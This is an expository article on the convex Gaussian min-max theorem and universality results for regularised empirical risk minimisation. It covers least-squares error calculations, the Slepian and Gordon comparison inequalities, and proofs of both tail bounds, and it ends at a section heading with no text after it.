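# The convex Gaussian min-max theorem and the universality of empirical risk minimisers

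## Fitting models when samples and features are equally numerous

Statisticians use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT), a result in probability theory, to derive the exact error of a fitted model that has about as many parameters as observations. The theorem replaces an optimisation problem that contains a large random matrix with a much simpler one that contains only random vectors. It requires the entries of the matrix to be Gaussian (normally distributed), which real data seldom are. Universality theorems give conditions under which data with other distributions lead to the same error in the limit. Both kinds of theorem concern regression and classification models fitted by minimising an average loss.

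### The linear model and its estimators

Suppose a researcher has records of $n$ patients. For patient $i$ there is a response $y_i$, say blood pressure, and a vector $x_i$ of $p$ measurements, the features. The linear model assumes that

$$y_i = x_i^\top \theta^\star + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\theta^\star$ is an unknown vector of $p$ coefficients and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The feature vectors, stacked as rows, form the $n \times p$ design matrix $X$. In classification the response is a label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the features affect only the probability of each label. Logistic regression, for instance, takes the probability of $+1$ to be $1/(1+e^{-x_i^\top\theta^\star})$.

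Regularised empirical risk minimisation estimates $\theta^\star$ by

$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta\in\mathbb{R}^p}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i, x_i^\top\theta) + r(\theta).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction $t = x_i^\top\theta$ lies from the response, and the penalty $r$ adds a cost for large or complicated parameter vectors. Much of the statistical literature calls $\hat\theta$ an M-estimator, a term that goes back to Peter Huber's work on robust statistics. Four losses recur throughout the theory:

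- The squared loss, $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, gives least squares when there is no penalty.
- The absolute loss, $|y-t|$, grows only linearly, so a single wild response has limited influence on the fit.
- The Huber loss equals $u^2/2$ when the residual $u=y-t$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and $|u|-\tfrac12$ outside that range. It behaves like the squared loss for small residuals and like the absolute loss for large ones.
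- The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yt})$, is the usual choice for labels $\pm1$.

All four are convex in $t$, and the two standard penalties are also convex. The ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ shrinks all coefficients towards zero, while the Lasso penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$ can set many of them exactly to zero. The user chooses the strength $\lambda>0$. Least squares needs a penalty or some other selection rule when $p>n$, because infinitely many parameter vectors then minimise the loss.

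Authors scale the problem differently. Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, give each entry of the design matrix a variance of one over the number of features. Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, instead divide the inner product $x_i^\top\theta$ by $\sqrt n$. Both conventions keep predictions at a stable size as the dimension grows, and rescaling converts one to the other.

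### Training, test and estimation error

The training error is the average loss of $\hat\theta$ on the $n$ samples used to fit it. Some authors include the penalty, which makes the training error the minimum value of the whole objective. The test error is the expected loss on a fresh sample $(x_0,y_0)$ from the same distribution. The estimation error is the squared distance $\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_2^2$.

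In the linear model these quantities have a simple relation. Measure the test error by the squared residual, without the factor $\tfrac12$, and let the features have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Then

$$\text{test error} = \sigma^2 + (\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star).$$

No method can remove the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The remaining term is the excess prediction error, which equals the estimation error when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. For general losses, it is natural to study the test score $x_0^\top\hat\theta$. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* that many measures of performance, such as the classification error, depend on the fitted model only through the distribution of this score.

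### Why the classical theory stops short

Classical statistics holds $p$ fixed while $n$ grows, and Huber's theory is the model case. For a single unknown location $\mu$ and a convex loss with derivative $\psi$, Huber showed under mild conditions that $\sqrt n(\hat\mu-\mu)$ becomes Gaussian with variance $\mathbb{E}[\psi(\varepsilon)^2]/\mathbb{E}[\psi'(\varepsilon)]^2$. *Asymptotic normality of robust $M$-estimators with convex penalty* (2021) takes this formula as its starting point. This exact constant lets a statistician rank losses for a given noise distribution. In 1973 Huber extended the result to regression with a growing number of features, provided that $p^2/n\to0$. General M-estimation theory relaxes this condition to $p/n\to0$ if the noise has mean zero, according to *On Bayesian robust regression with diverging number of predictors* (2015).

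Training and test error agree in this classical setting. For any single parameter vector, the law of large numbers brings the average loss on the sample close to its expectation. With few parameters, this holds for all candidate vectors at once, including the one the fitting procedure selects. The largest gap over all candidates is typically bounded by $C\sqrt{p/n}$, which vanishes as $n$ grows if $p$ stays fixed.

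In the proportional regime, $n$ and $p$ both tend to infinity while $p/n$ tends to a constant $\gamma>0$. Then $C\sqrt{p/n}$ tends to $C\sqrt\gamma$ instead of zero, and the bound no longer forces training and test error to converge. Saeed and Montanari (2026), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, stress that the two errors do not match in the setting they study, so uniform bounds of this kind are not enough. Bellec and Koriyama (2023), in *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator*, point out that consistency also fails, because the estimation error no longer tends to zero. They also cite work by Sur and Candès in which logistic regression departs clearly from the classical predictions once there are fewer than ten samples per feature, so the regime matters well before $n$ and $p$ are equal.

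A large literature on high-dimensional statistics allows many features, but most of its results are order-wise, meaning that they bound the error up to an unspecified constant. Thrampoulidis and colleagues object that such constants are too loose for comparing estimators. If one method has error at most $C_1p/n$ and another at most $C_2p/n$, and neither constant is sharp, a user cannot tell from the bounds which method to prefer or which $\lambda$ to choose.

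### Least squares with two samples per feature

Least squares shows the effect in a calculation short enough to follow in full. Take no penalty and $p<n$, and assume that $X$ has linearly independent columns. The estimator is then

$$\hat\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y=\theta^\star+(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon .$$

Start with the training error. The fitted values are $Py$, where $P=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ projects onto the $p$-dimensional space that the columns of $X$ span. The residuals are therefore $(I-P)\varepsilon$: the noise minus the part of it that lies in that space. Since $n-p$ of the $n$ dimensions remain, the expected training error is

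$$\frac{\sigma^2(n-p)}{n}=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac pn\Big).$$

For the test error, insert $\hat\theta-\theta^\star$ into the formula for the excess prediction error and average over the noise. The result is $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}[\Sigma(X^\top X)^{-1}]$. If the rows of $X$ are Gaussian with mean zero and $n>p+1$, the average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$, so the expected test error is

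$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big).$$

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) give this derivation in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. The answer does not involve the true coefficients or the covariance of the features.

When $\sigma^2=1$ and $n=2p$, the training error is $\tfrac12$ at every size, and the excess prediction error is $p/(p-1)$, which tends to 1 as $p$ grows. The excess is about 1.01 with 200 patients and 100 measurements, and 1.0002 with 10,000 patients and 5,000 measurements. Having fifty times as many patients barely helps because the number of unknowns grows at the same rate. With only 10 measurements, 10,000 patients would bring the excess down to about 0.001.

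For a general ratio $\gamma<1$ the excess tends to $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\sigma^2=1$ the limits are as follows.

| Features per sample, $\gamma$ | Training error | Test error | Excess prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 9.00 |

The training error falls as features are added, while the test error grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A common correction for overfitting adds $2\sigma^2p/n$ to the training error. At $\gamma=\tfrac12$ this gives 1.5, which is the correct error for new responses from the same patients. For new patients the error is 2, because their features differ from those in the sample. The two errors are nearly equal when $p$ is much smaller than $n$.

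### Terms from convex analysis and probability

Unlike least squares, the Lasso, Huber and logistic estimators have no explicit solution, so an exact analysis must work with the minimisation problem itself.

A function $F(w,u)$ is convex-concave if it is convex in $w$ for every fixed $u$ and concave in $u$ for every fixed $w$. An example is $F(w,u)=uw-u^2/2$, a straight line in $w$ and a downward parabola in $u$. A saddle point is a pair $(w^\star,u^\star)$ such that

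$$F(w^\star,u)\le F(w^\star,u^\star)\le F(w,u^\star)\quad\text{for all } w,u .$$

In the example it is $(0,0)$. The example's maximum over $u$ is $w^2/2$, so the squared loss can be written as a maximum. Writing each loss term this way turns least squares into a min-max problem in which the design matrix appears only in the product $u^\top X\theta$, and the CGMT applies to problems of that form.

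The Moreau envelope of a convex function $f$ is a smoothed version of it,

$$e_f(x;\tau)=\min_v\Big\{f(v)+\frac{(x-v)^2}{2\tau}\Big\},\qquad \tau>0,$$

and the proximal operator $\operatorname{prox}_f(x;\tau)$ returns the $v$ that attains the minimum. For $f(v)=|v|$ the proximal operator is soft-thresholding, which moves $x$ towards zero by $\tau$ and stops at zero. With $\tau=1$ it sends 3 to 2 and 0.4 to 0. The envelope of $|v|$ with $\tau=1$ is exactly the Huber loss. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero the envelope approaches $f$ itself, and as $\tau$ grows it flattens towards the minimum value of $f$. Its slope in $x$ is $(x-\operatorname{prox}_f(x;\tau))/\tau$, a formula that *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions* (2020) lists among the basic facts. The envelope therefore has a derivative even where $f$ has a corner, which makes it convenient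 for the absolute loss and the Lasso penalty.

A sequence of random variables $Z_n$ converges in probability to a constant $c$ if, for every $\epsilon>0$, the probability that $|Z_n-c|$ exceeds $\epsilon$ tends to zero. For example, the share of heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin converges in probability to $\tfrac12$. A random variable $Z$ is subgaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian, meaning that $\mathbb{P}(|Z|>t)\le 2e^{-t^2/K^2}$ for some constant $K$ and all $t>0$. A coin flip with values $\pm1$ is subgaussian, but an exponentially distributed waiting time is not. A random vector is usually called subgaussian if its projections onto all unit vectors satisfy this bound with the same $K$.

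### A programme in two steps

The least-squares calculation used the Gaussian assumption only to average $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. Patil and colleagues instead assume that the features are a linear transformation of independent entries with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than four finite moments. Random matrix theory then shows that the trace in the excess error has a limit that does not depend on the distribution of the entries, so it can be computed for Gaussian entries, which gives $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Features built from coin flips thus lead to the same limiting error as Gaussian features. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit under similar conditions.

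Research on other estimators follows this pattern, starting with an exact solution of the Gaussian case. Thrampoulidis and colleagues used the CGMT to solve it for a wide class of convex losses and penalties, assuming the design matrix has independent Gaussian entries. They showed that the squared estimation error converges in probability to a constant, which they obtain from an optimisation problem in four scalar variables. Other techniques include random matrix theory and the analysis of message-passing algorithms, and Yaakoubi and colleagues observe that under Gaussian designs all of these techniques lead to essentially the same equations.

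The second task is to prove that other data have the same limit. Han and Shen (2022), in *Universality of Regularized Regression Estimators in High Dimensions*, describe the results of the CGMT as "largely a specific Gaussian theory" and set out to extend them to design matrices with independent non-Gaussian entries. This kind of extension always needs conditions. Hastie and colleagues hypothesised universality for ridge regression on neural network features, but did not expect it to hold for every data distribution. Zhang and colleagues add that replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance can still give the wrong error, because the error may depend on the full joint distribution of features and labels.

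## The theorem and its proof

The CGMT compares the optimal values of two random min-max problems. Let $G$ be an $n\times p$ matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries, and let $g\in\mathbb{R}^n$ and $h\in\mathbb{R}^p$ be independent vectors with entries of the same kind. The vector $w$ ranges over a set $S_w\subset\mathbb{R}^p$, the vector $u$ ranges over a set $S_u\subset\mathbb{R}^n$, and $\psi(w,u)$ is a continuous function. The primary problem contains the full matrix:

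$$\Phi(G)=\min_{w\in S_w}\max_{u\in S_u}\big\{u^\top Gw+\psi(w,u)\big\}.$$

The auxiliary problem has the same sets and the same $\psi$, but two simpler terms take the place of $u^\top Gw$:

$$\phi(g,h)=\min_{w\in S_w}\max_{u\in S_u}\big\{\|w\|\,g^\top u+\|u\|\,h^\top w+\psi(w,u)\big\}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length. Least squares in the linear model takes the primary form if $w=\theta-\theta^\star$ denotes the error of a candidate $\theta$. With design matrix $G$ the residual vector is $\varepsilon-Gw$, and

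$$\tfrac12\|\varepsilon-Gw\|^2=\max_u\big\{u^\top(Gw-\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\|u\|^2\big\}.$$

Multiplying the whole objective by $n$ and adding the penalty gives $\psi(w,u)=-u^\top\varepsilon-\tfrac12\|u\|^2+n\,r(\theta^\star+w)$. For another convex loss $L$, the conjugate function $L^*(u)=\sup_v\{u^\top v-L(v)\}$ replaces $\tfrac12\|u\|^2$. The function $\psi$ may be random, as it is here because of the noise, but it must be independent of $G$. In classification the labels depend on the features, so one must first separate the component of each feature vector along $\theta^\star$ from the rest.

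With 10,000 patients and 5,000 measurements, the matrix has 50 million random entries, while $g$ and $h$ together have 15,000. The replacement is plausible because, for any fixed $w$ and $u$, $Gw$ has the same distribution as $\|w\|g$, and $G^\top u$ has the same distribution as $\|u\|h$. The two objectives still differ as random functions of $(w,u)$, since $u^\top Gw$ has variance $\|w\|^2\|u\|^2$ and the sum of the two terms that replace it has twice that variance.

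Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, proved two bounds that hold for all $n$, $p$ and $c$:

- **Lower tail.** If $S_w$ and $S_u$ are compact (closed and bounded), then $\mathbb{P}(\Phi<c)\le 2\,\mathbb{P}(\phi\le c)$.
- **Upper tail.** If, in addition, both sets are convex and $\psi$ is convex-concave, then $\mathbb{P}(\Phi>c)\le 2\,\mathbb{P}(\phi\ge c)$.

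Adding the lower-tail bound at $c=\mu-t$ to the upper-tail bound at $c=\mu+t$ gives, for every $\mu$ and every $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(|\Phi-\mu|>t)\le 2\,\mathbb{P}(|\phi-\mu|\ge t).$$

If the auxiliary value converges in probability to a constant, the primary value converges to the same constant. Later versions allow correlated entries in $G$.

### Slepian's lemma

The proof rests on a result that David Slepian published in 1962. Take two families of jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, $X_1,\dots,X_N$ and $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$, and suppose that

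$$\mathbb{E}X_i^2=\mathbb{E}Y_i^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}X_iX_j\le\mathbb{E}Y_iY_j\quad\text{for all } i,j.$$

Then $\mathbb{P}(\max_i X_i<t)\le\mathbb{P}(\max_i Y_i<t)$ for every $t$, as stated in *Persistence of Gaussian processes* (2015). Variables with smaller correlations thus tend to have a larger maximum. For example, two standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$ have an expected maximum of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$, which is 0.56 when they are independent, 0.40 when $\rho=\tfrac12$, and zero when they coincide.

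The usual proof moves gradually from one family to the other. Take $X$ and $Y$ independent of each other and let $Z_t=\sqrt{1-t}\,X+\sqrt t\,Y$, which equals $X$ at $t=0$ and $Y$ at $t=1$. For a smooth function $f$ that does not grow too fast,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}f(Z_t)=\frac12\sum_{i,j}\big(\mathbb{E}Y_iY_j-\mathbb{E}X_iX_j\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_i\partial_jf(Z_t)\big].$$

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) applies this interpolation to a soft maximum, a smooth approximation such as $f(x)=\beta^{-1}\log\sum_ie^{\beta x_i}$, which exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\log N)/\beta$. The terms with $i=j$ vanish because the variances agree, and every other term is negative or zero because the mixed second derivatives of $f$ are negative, so $\mathbb{E}f(Z_t)$ falls as $t$ increases. Letting $\beta\to\infty$ gives $\mathbb{E}\max_iY_i\le\mathbb{E}\max_iX_i$. Replacing the soft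 maximum with a smoothed indicator function gives the inequality for probabilities.

The derivative formula uses an integration by parts that holds only for Gaussian variables. For other distributions, the formula has extra terms involving third and higher moments, and the comparison can fail. For example, two independent coin flips with values $\pm1$ have an expected maximum of 0.50. Two standard Gaussians with correlation 0.1 have the same variances and a larger covariance, but their expected maximum is 0.535, the reverse of the order in Slepian's lemma.

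The lemma remains true with a separate threshold $\lambda_i$ for each index. As *Sharp Time–Data Tradeoffs for Linear Inverse Problems* (2015) records, the event that at least one $X_i$ exceeds its $\lambda_i$ is at least as likely as the corresponding event for $Y$. Non-random offsets in the CGMT, such as $\psi$, can therefore go into the thresholds. The lemma also requires equal variances. *Some Comparisons for Gaussian Processes* notes that this condition often prevents the lemma from being applied, and the primary and auxiliary objectives violate it.

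### Gordon's theorem

Yehoram Gordon extended the comparison in 1985 from maxima to min-max values. If the variables form a table, with $X_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the min-max value is the smallest of the row maxima, $\min_i\max_jX_{ij}$. *The value of random zero-sum games* (Cosson and Massoulié, 2026) gives three conditions for two such tables, $X$ and $Y$, of jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero: matching entries have the same variance; the covariance of two entries in the same row is no larger in $X$ than in $Y$; and the covariance of two entries in different rows is no smaller in $X$ than in $Y$.

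For any thresholds $\lambda_{ij}$, it is then at least as likely for $X$ as for $Y$ that every row contains an entry at or above its threshold. With all thresholds equal to $c$ this becomes

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\min_i\max_jX_{ij}\ge c\Big)\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}\Big(\min_i\max_jY_{ij}\ge c\Big).$$

For a table with one row, the result reduces to Slepian's lemma. With several rows, smaller correlations within a row raise that row's maximum. Larger correlations across rows make the row maxima rise and fall together, so a single row with an unusually low maximum is less likely to pull down the minimum over rows.

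Gordon's original proof is involved, but Jean-Pierre Kahane found a shorter one in 1986 that uses the interpolation above. Let $s_{ij}$ be a smooth increasing function of $x_{ij}$ that climbs from 0 to 1 near $\lambda_{ij}$. The function

$$f(x)=\prod_i\Big[1-\prod_j\big(1-s_{ij}(x_{ij})\big)\Big]$$

approximates the indicator of the event that every row reaches a threshold somewhere. Differentiating it in two entries of the same row gives a value that is negative or zero, and in two entries of different rows a value that is positive or zero. Under Gordon's conditions every term in the derivative formula is then negative or zero, so $\mathbb{E}f(Y)\le\mathbb{E}f(X)$.

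### Proof of the lower-tail bound

To apply Gordon's theorem, let each $w$ label a row and each $u$ a column, and assume for now that $S_w$ and $S_u$ are finite. The variances have to match first. Draw one more standard Gaussian number $z$, independent of everything else, and define

$$X(w,u)=u^\top Gw+z\|w\|\|u\|,\qquad Y(w,u)=\|w\|\,g^\top u+\|u\|\,h^\top w .$$

Both now have variance $2\|w\|^2\|u\|^2$. For two pairs $(w,u)$ and $(w',u')$ the covariances are

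$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}X(w,u)X(w',u')&=(w\cdot w')(u\cdot u')+\|w\|\|w'\|\|u\|\|u'\|,\\
\mathbb{E}Y(w,u)Y(w',u')&=\|w\|\|w'\|(u\cdot u')+\|u\|\|u'\|(w\cdot w').
\end{aligned}$$

The covariance of $X$ minus that of $Y$ is a product:

$$\big(\|w\|\|w'\|-w\cdot w'\big)\big(\|u\|\|u'\|-u\cdot u'\big).$$

An inner product never exceeds the product of the lengths, so neither factor is negative. Within a row $w=w'$, the first factor is zero and the covariances agree. Across rows the covariance of $X$ is at least as large as that of $Y$. These are Gordon's conditions. With threshold $c-\psi(w,u)$ for the pair $(w,u)$, his theorem gives

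$$\mathbb{P}(\widetilde\Phi<c)\le\mathbb{P}(\phi<c),\qquad \widetilde\Phi=\min_w\max_u\big\{u^\top Gw+z\|w\|\|u\|+\psi(w,u)\big\}.$$

The proof extends to infinite compact sets by covering $S_w$ and $S_u$ with finite grids so that every point lies within distance $\delta$ of a grid point. Let $R_w$ and $R_u$ be the largest lengths in the two sets, and let $\|G\|$ be the largest singular value of $G$. Restricting both variables to the grids raises $\widetilde\Phi$ by at most $(\|G\|+|z|)R_u\delta$ plus the change in $\psi$. The same restriction lowers $\phi$ by at most $(\|g\|+\|h\|)R_w\delta$ plus the change in $\psi$. Since $\psi$ is continuous on a compact set, it is uniformly continuous, so its change tends to zero as $\delta\to0$. The random factors are finite with probability one, so for fixed $n$ and $p$ the other error terms also tend to zero. In the limit, $\mathbb{P}(\widetilde\Phi<c)\le\mathbb{P}(\phi\le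 c)$.

The extra term remains to be removed. When $z<0$, it lowers the objective at every pair $(w,u)$, so $\widetilde\Phi\le\Phi$. Hence $\widetilde\Phi<c$ whenever $\Phi<c$ and $z<0$. These two events are independent and $z<0$ has probability one half, so

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{P}(\Phi<c)\le\mathbb{P}(\widetilde\Phi<c)\le\mathbb{P}(\phi\le c).$$

This is the lower-tail bound, and the factor 2 comes from dropping $z$. The factor matters little because users apply the bound where the right-hand side is close to zero. Dropping $z$ also prepares for the upper-tail bound. The term $z\|w\|\|u\|$ is convex in $u$ for positive $z$ and concave in $w$ for negative $z$, so it would destroy the convex-concave structure of a problem whatever the sign of $z$.

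### Uses that need no convexity

No step so far used convexity. The lower-tail bound therefore covers sets such as the unit sphere, and its best-known application concerns the smallest singular value of $G$ when $n>p$. This value is the minimum of $\|Gw\|$ over unit vectors $w$, and $\|Gw\|$ is in turn the maximum of $u^\top Gw$ over unit vectors $u$. With $\psi=0$ the auxiliary value is simply $\|g\|-\|h\|$, which is close to $\sqrt n-\sqrt p$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues obtain

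$$\mathbb{P}\big(\sigma_{\min}(G)<\sqrt n-\sqrt p-t\big)\le4e^{-t^2/4}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $p=5{,}000$ the centre is 29.3, and $t=6$ shows that the smallest singular value exceeds 23.2 with probability above 0.9995.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, used the one-sided theorem to bound the largest test error among linear predictors that lie in a given compact set and fit noisy training data exactly. The set need not be convex. For predictors of length at most $B$, the bound is close to $B^2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the feature covariance. They state that their proof depends crucially on Gaussian features, and they leave other distributions open.

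### Proof of the upper-tail bound

Without convexity the upper-tail bound can fail, as it does for the unit spheres if we now take $n=5{,}000$ and $p=10{,}000$. The matrix $G$ then has more columns than rows, so some unit vector $w$ satisfies $Gw=0$ and the primary value is exactly zero. The auxiliary value is still $\|g\|-\|h\|$, which is now about $-29.3$. The lower-tail bound holds but is far from tight. The upper-tail bound fails at $c=-15$, because $\Phi>c$ is certain and $\phi\ge c$ is extremely unlikely. If solid balls replace the spheres, the sets become convex and both values are zero.

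Convexity enters the proof at a single point, the exchange of minimum and maximum. For compact convex sets and a continuous convex-concave objective, the classical minimax theorem gives

$$\Phi=\max_{u\in S_u}\min_{w\in S_w}\big\{u^\top Gw+\psi(w,u)\big\},$$

and hence

$$-\Phi=\min_{u\in S_u}\max_{w\in S_w}\big\{-u^\top Gw-\psi(w,u)\big\}.$$

This is another primary problem, with the roles of $w$ and $u$ exchanged. Since $-G$ has the same distribution as $G$, the lower-tail bound applies to it. Changing the signs of $g$ and $h$ does not affect their distribution either, so the result reads

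$$\mathbb{P}(-\Phi<c)\le2\,\mathbb{P}(-\phi'\le c),\qquad \phi'=\max_{u\in S_u}\min_{w\in S_w}\big\{\|w\|g^\top u+\|u\|h^\top w+\psi(w,u)\big\}.$$

Here $\phi'$ is the auxiliary problem with the minimum and maximum swapped. A max-min never exceeds the corresponding min-max, so $\phi'\le\phi$, and hence $-\phi'\le c$ implies $-\phi\le c$. Replacing $c$ by $-c$ gives $\mathbb{P}(\Phi>c)\le2\,\mathbb{P}(\phi\ge c)$, as required.

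The proof needs the min-max and max-min values to be equal only for the primary problem. The auxiliary problem is generally not convex-concave, because $\|u\|h^\top w$ is convex in $u$ whenever $h^\top w>0$, but the inequality $\phi'\le\phi$ holds regardless. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the convexity conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since any other argument that establishes equality in the primary problem would also work.

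Cosson and Massoulié applied the two-sided bound outside statistics, to a two-player game with an $n\times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian payoffs. One player chooses a probability distribution over the rows and the other chooses one over the columns. These sets of distributions are compact and convex and $\psi$ is zero, so the theorem bounds both tails. They proved that the standard deviation of the game's value is of order $1/n$. Numerical experiments had suggested this in the 1980s, but the best earlier bound was of order $1/\sqrt n$.

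Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show how tightly the primary value concentrates. The auxiliary value changes by at most $\sqrt2\,R_wR_u$ times the distance that the combined vector $(g,h)$ moves, and a function of Gaussian variables with this property stays close to its mean. For a fixed $\psi$ satisfying the convexity conditions,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\Phi-\mathbb{E}\phi|>t\big)\le4\exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{4R_w^2R_u^2}\Big).$$

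In least squares, $u$ corresponds to the residual vector, so $R_u$ is of order $\sqrt n$, while the objective is of order $n$. If $R_w$ stays fixed, the probability of a deviation of one per cent of $n$ decays exponentially in $n$.

### How the theorem became two-sided

Gordon published the min-max theorem for Gaussian matrices in 1988, for the case where $S_u$ is the unit sphere and $\psi$ depends only on $w$. For decades mathematicians used it only for lower bounds. In 2013 Mihailo Stojnic combined it with convex duality to show that known thresholds for recovering sparse vectors by $\ell_1$ minimisation are exact, and to find the error of a constrained Lasso when the noise is small.

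Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi turned this idea into a general theorem with explicit conditions. Their main addition was to remove the term in $z$ before exchanging minimum and maximum, because the primary problem is convex only after this removal. Their 2015 paper, *Regularized Linear Regression*, presented the framework for regression with general losses and penalties, and Cosson and Massoulié credit it with extending Gordon's inequality to arbitrary compact sets. In 2016, Thrampoulidis and colleagues applied the theorem to a wide class of M-estimators and derived their limiting error. Liang and Sur (2020), in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*, used the theorem for boosting, a method that builds a classifier from many weak rules.

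### From the optimal value to the minimiser

A statistician wants to know the estimation error $\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|^2$, which depends on the minimiser $\hat w=\hat\theta-\theta^\star$, but both bounds concern optimal values. The minimiser of the auxiliary problem does not approximate $\hat w$, because $g$ and $h$ are random vectors independent of the data. The argument gets from optimal values to minimisers by comparing two minima.

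Suppose one wants to show that $\hat w$ avoids a closed set $S\subset S_w$, for instance all $w$ whose length differs from some number $\alpha_*$ by at least $\eta$. Let $\Phi_S$ and $\phi_S$ be the primary and auxiliary values when $w$ may range only over $S$. Suppose also that there are constants $d$ and $\delta>0$ such that, with probability tending to one,

$$\phi<d+\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\phi_S>d+2\delta .$$

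The upper-tail bound, applied to the full problem, shows that $\Phi\le d+\delta$ with probability tending to one. The lower-tail bound, applied to the restricted problem, shows that $\Phi_S\ge d+2\delta$ with probability tending to one. If a minimiser of the primary problem lay in $S$, the values $\Phi$ and $\Phi_S$ would be equal, which is then impossible. In terms of probabilities,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat w\in S)\le2\,\mathbb{P}(\phi\ge d+\delta)+2\,\mathbb{P}(\phi_S\le d+2\delta).$$

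Suppose, for example, that the auxiliary value converges to 0.70, and to 0.73 when the length of $w$ must differ from 1 by at least 0.1. With $d=0.70$ and $\delta=0.01$, the primary value is below 0.71 and the restricted primary value is above 0.72, so the length of $\hat w$ is between 0.9 and 1.1.

The full problem satisfies the convexity conditions, but the excluded set in this example, everything outside a thin shell, is not convex. The argument still works because it requires only a lower bound over the excluded set, and Gordon's theorem gives one for any compact set, convex or not.

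Thrampoulidis and colleagues ensure the gap through a growth condition. Let $v(w)$ be the auxiliary objective after maximising over $u$, and let $w_\phi$ be an auxiliary minimiser. They assume that $\phi$ and $\|w_\phi\|$ converge in probability to constants $d_*$ and $\alpha_*$, and that for some $\tau>0$, with probability tending to one,

$$v(w)\ge\phi+\tau\big(\|w\|-\|w_\phi\|\big)^2\quad\text{for all } w\in S_w.$$

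When $\|w_\phi\|$ is within $\eta/2$ of $\alpha_*$, the auxiliary objective is at least $\tau\eta^2/4$ above its minimum at any $w$ whose length differs from $\alpha_*$ by at least $\eta$. The length of the primary minimiser then converges to $\alpha_*$, and the estimation error converges to $\alpha_*^2$. The minimisers need not be unique, and any other norm can replace the Euclidean length. Other choices of $S$ give other properties of the minimiser, such as the share of its coordinates in a given range.

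If the auxiliary objective is flat, there is no gap, so the argument gives no conclusion. This happens for unpenalised least squares with $p>n$, whose minimisers have many different lengths.

### Unbounded problems

The theorem requires compact sets, but in a regression problem $\theta$ usually ranges over all of $\mathbb{R}^p$, and the maximum that represents the loss may run over all of $\mathbb{R}^n$. Applying the theorem therefore requires restricting both ranges to compact sets without changing the solution.

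Convexity allows $w$ to be restricted to a ball $\|w\|\le K$ with a fixed radius $K>\alpha_*$. The gap argument shows that, with probability tending to one, every minimiser over this ball has length close to $\alpha_*$ and so lies in its interior. If a minimiser of a convex function over a ball lies in the interior, it also minimises the function over the whole space. The problem has no minimisers outside the ball, because the segment from such a minimiser to one inside would consist entirely of minimisers and pass through lengths between $\alpha_*$ and $K$ that the gap argument has excluded.

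The bound on $u$ comes from the slope of the loss, because the maximising $u$ is a gradient (or subgradient, at a corner) of the loss at the residual vector. The absolute, Huber and logistic losses have slopes between $-1$ and $1$, so $u$ can be restricted to the cube $[-1,1]^n$ from the start. For the squared loss, the maximiser is $Gw-\varepsilon$, whose length is at most $K\|G\|+\|\varepsilon\|$. In the proportional regime, with noise of finite variance, this upper bound is below a constant times $\sqrt n$ with probability tending to one. Thrampoulidis and colleagues cover general losses in their 2016 analysis by requiring the loss to have gradients of length at most $C\sqrt n$ at residual vectors of length at most $c\sqrt n$.

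The 2014 paper instead showed that suitable finite radii exist for each data set and then took the largest radii over all possible data sets. These can be infinite because Gaussian entries are unbounded. Choosing radii that suffice with probability tending to one avoids this difficulty. When the radii suffice, the bounded and unbounded problems have the same solutions, and the probability that they do not suffice adds only a vanishing term to each bound.

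## From the theorem to an exact error formula

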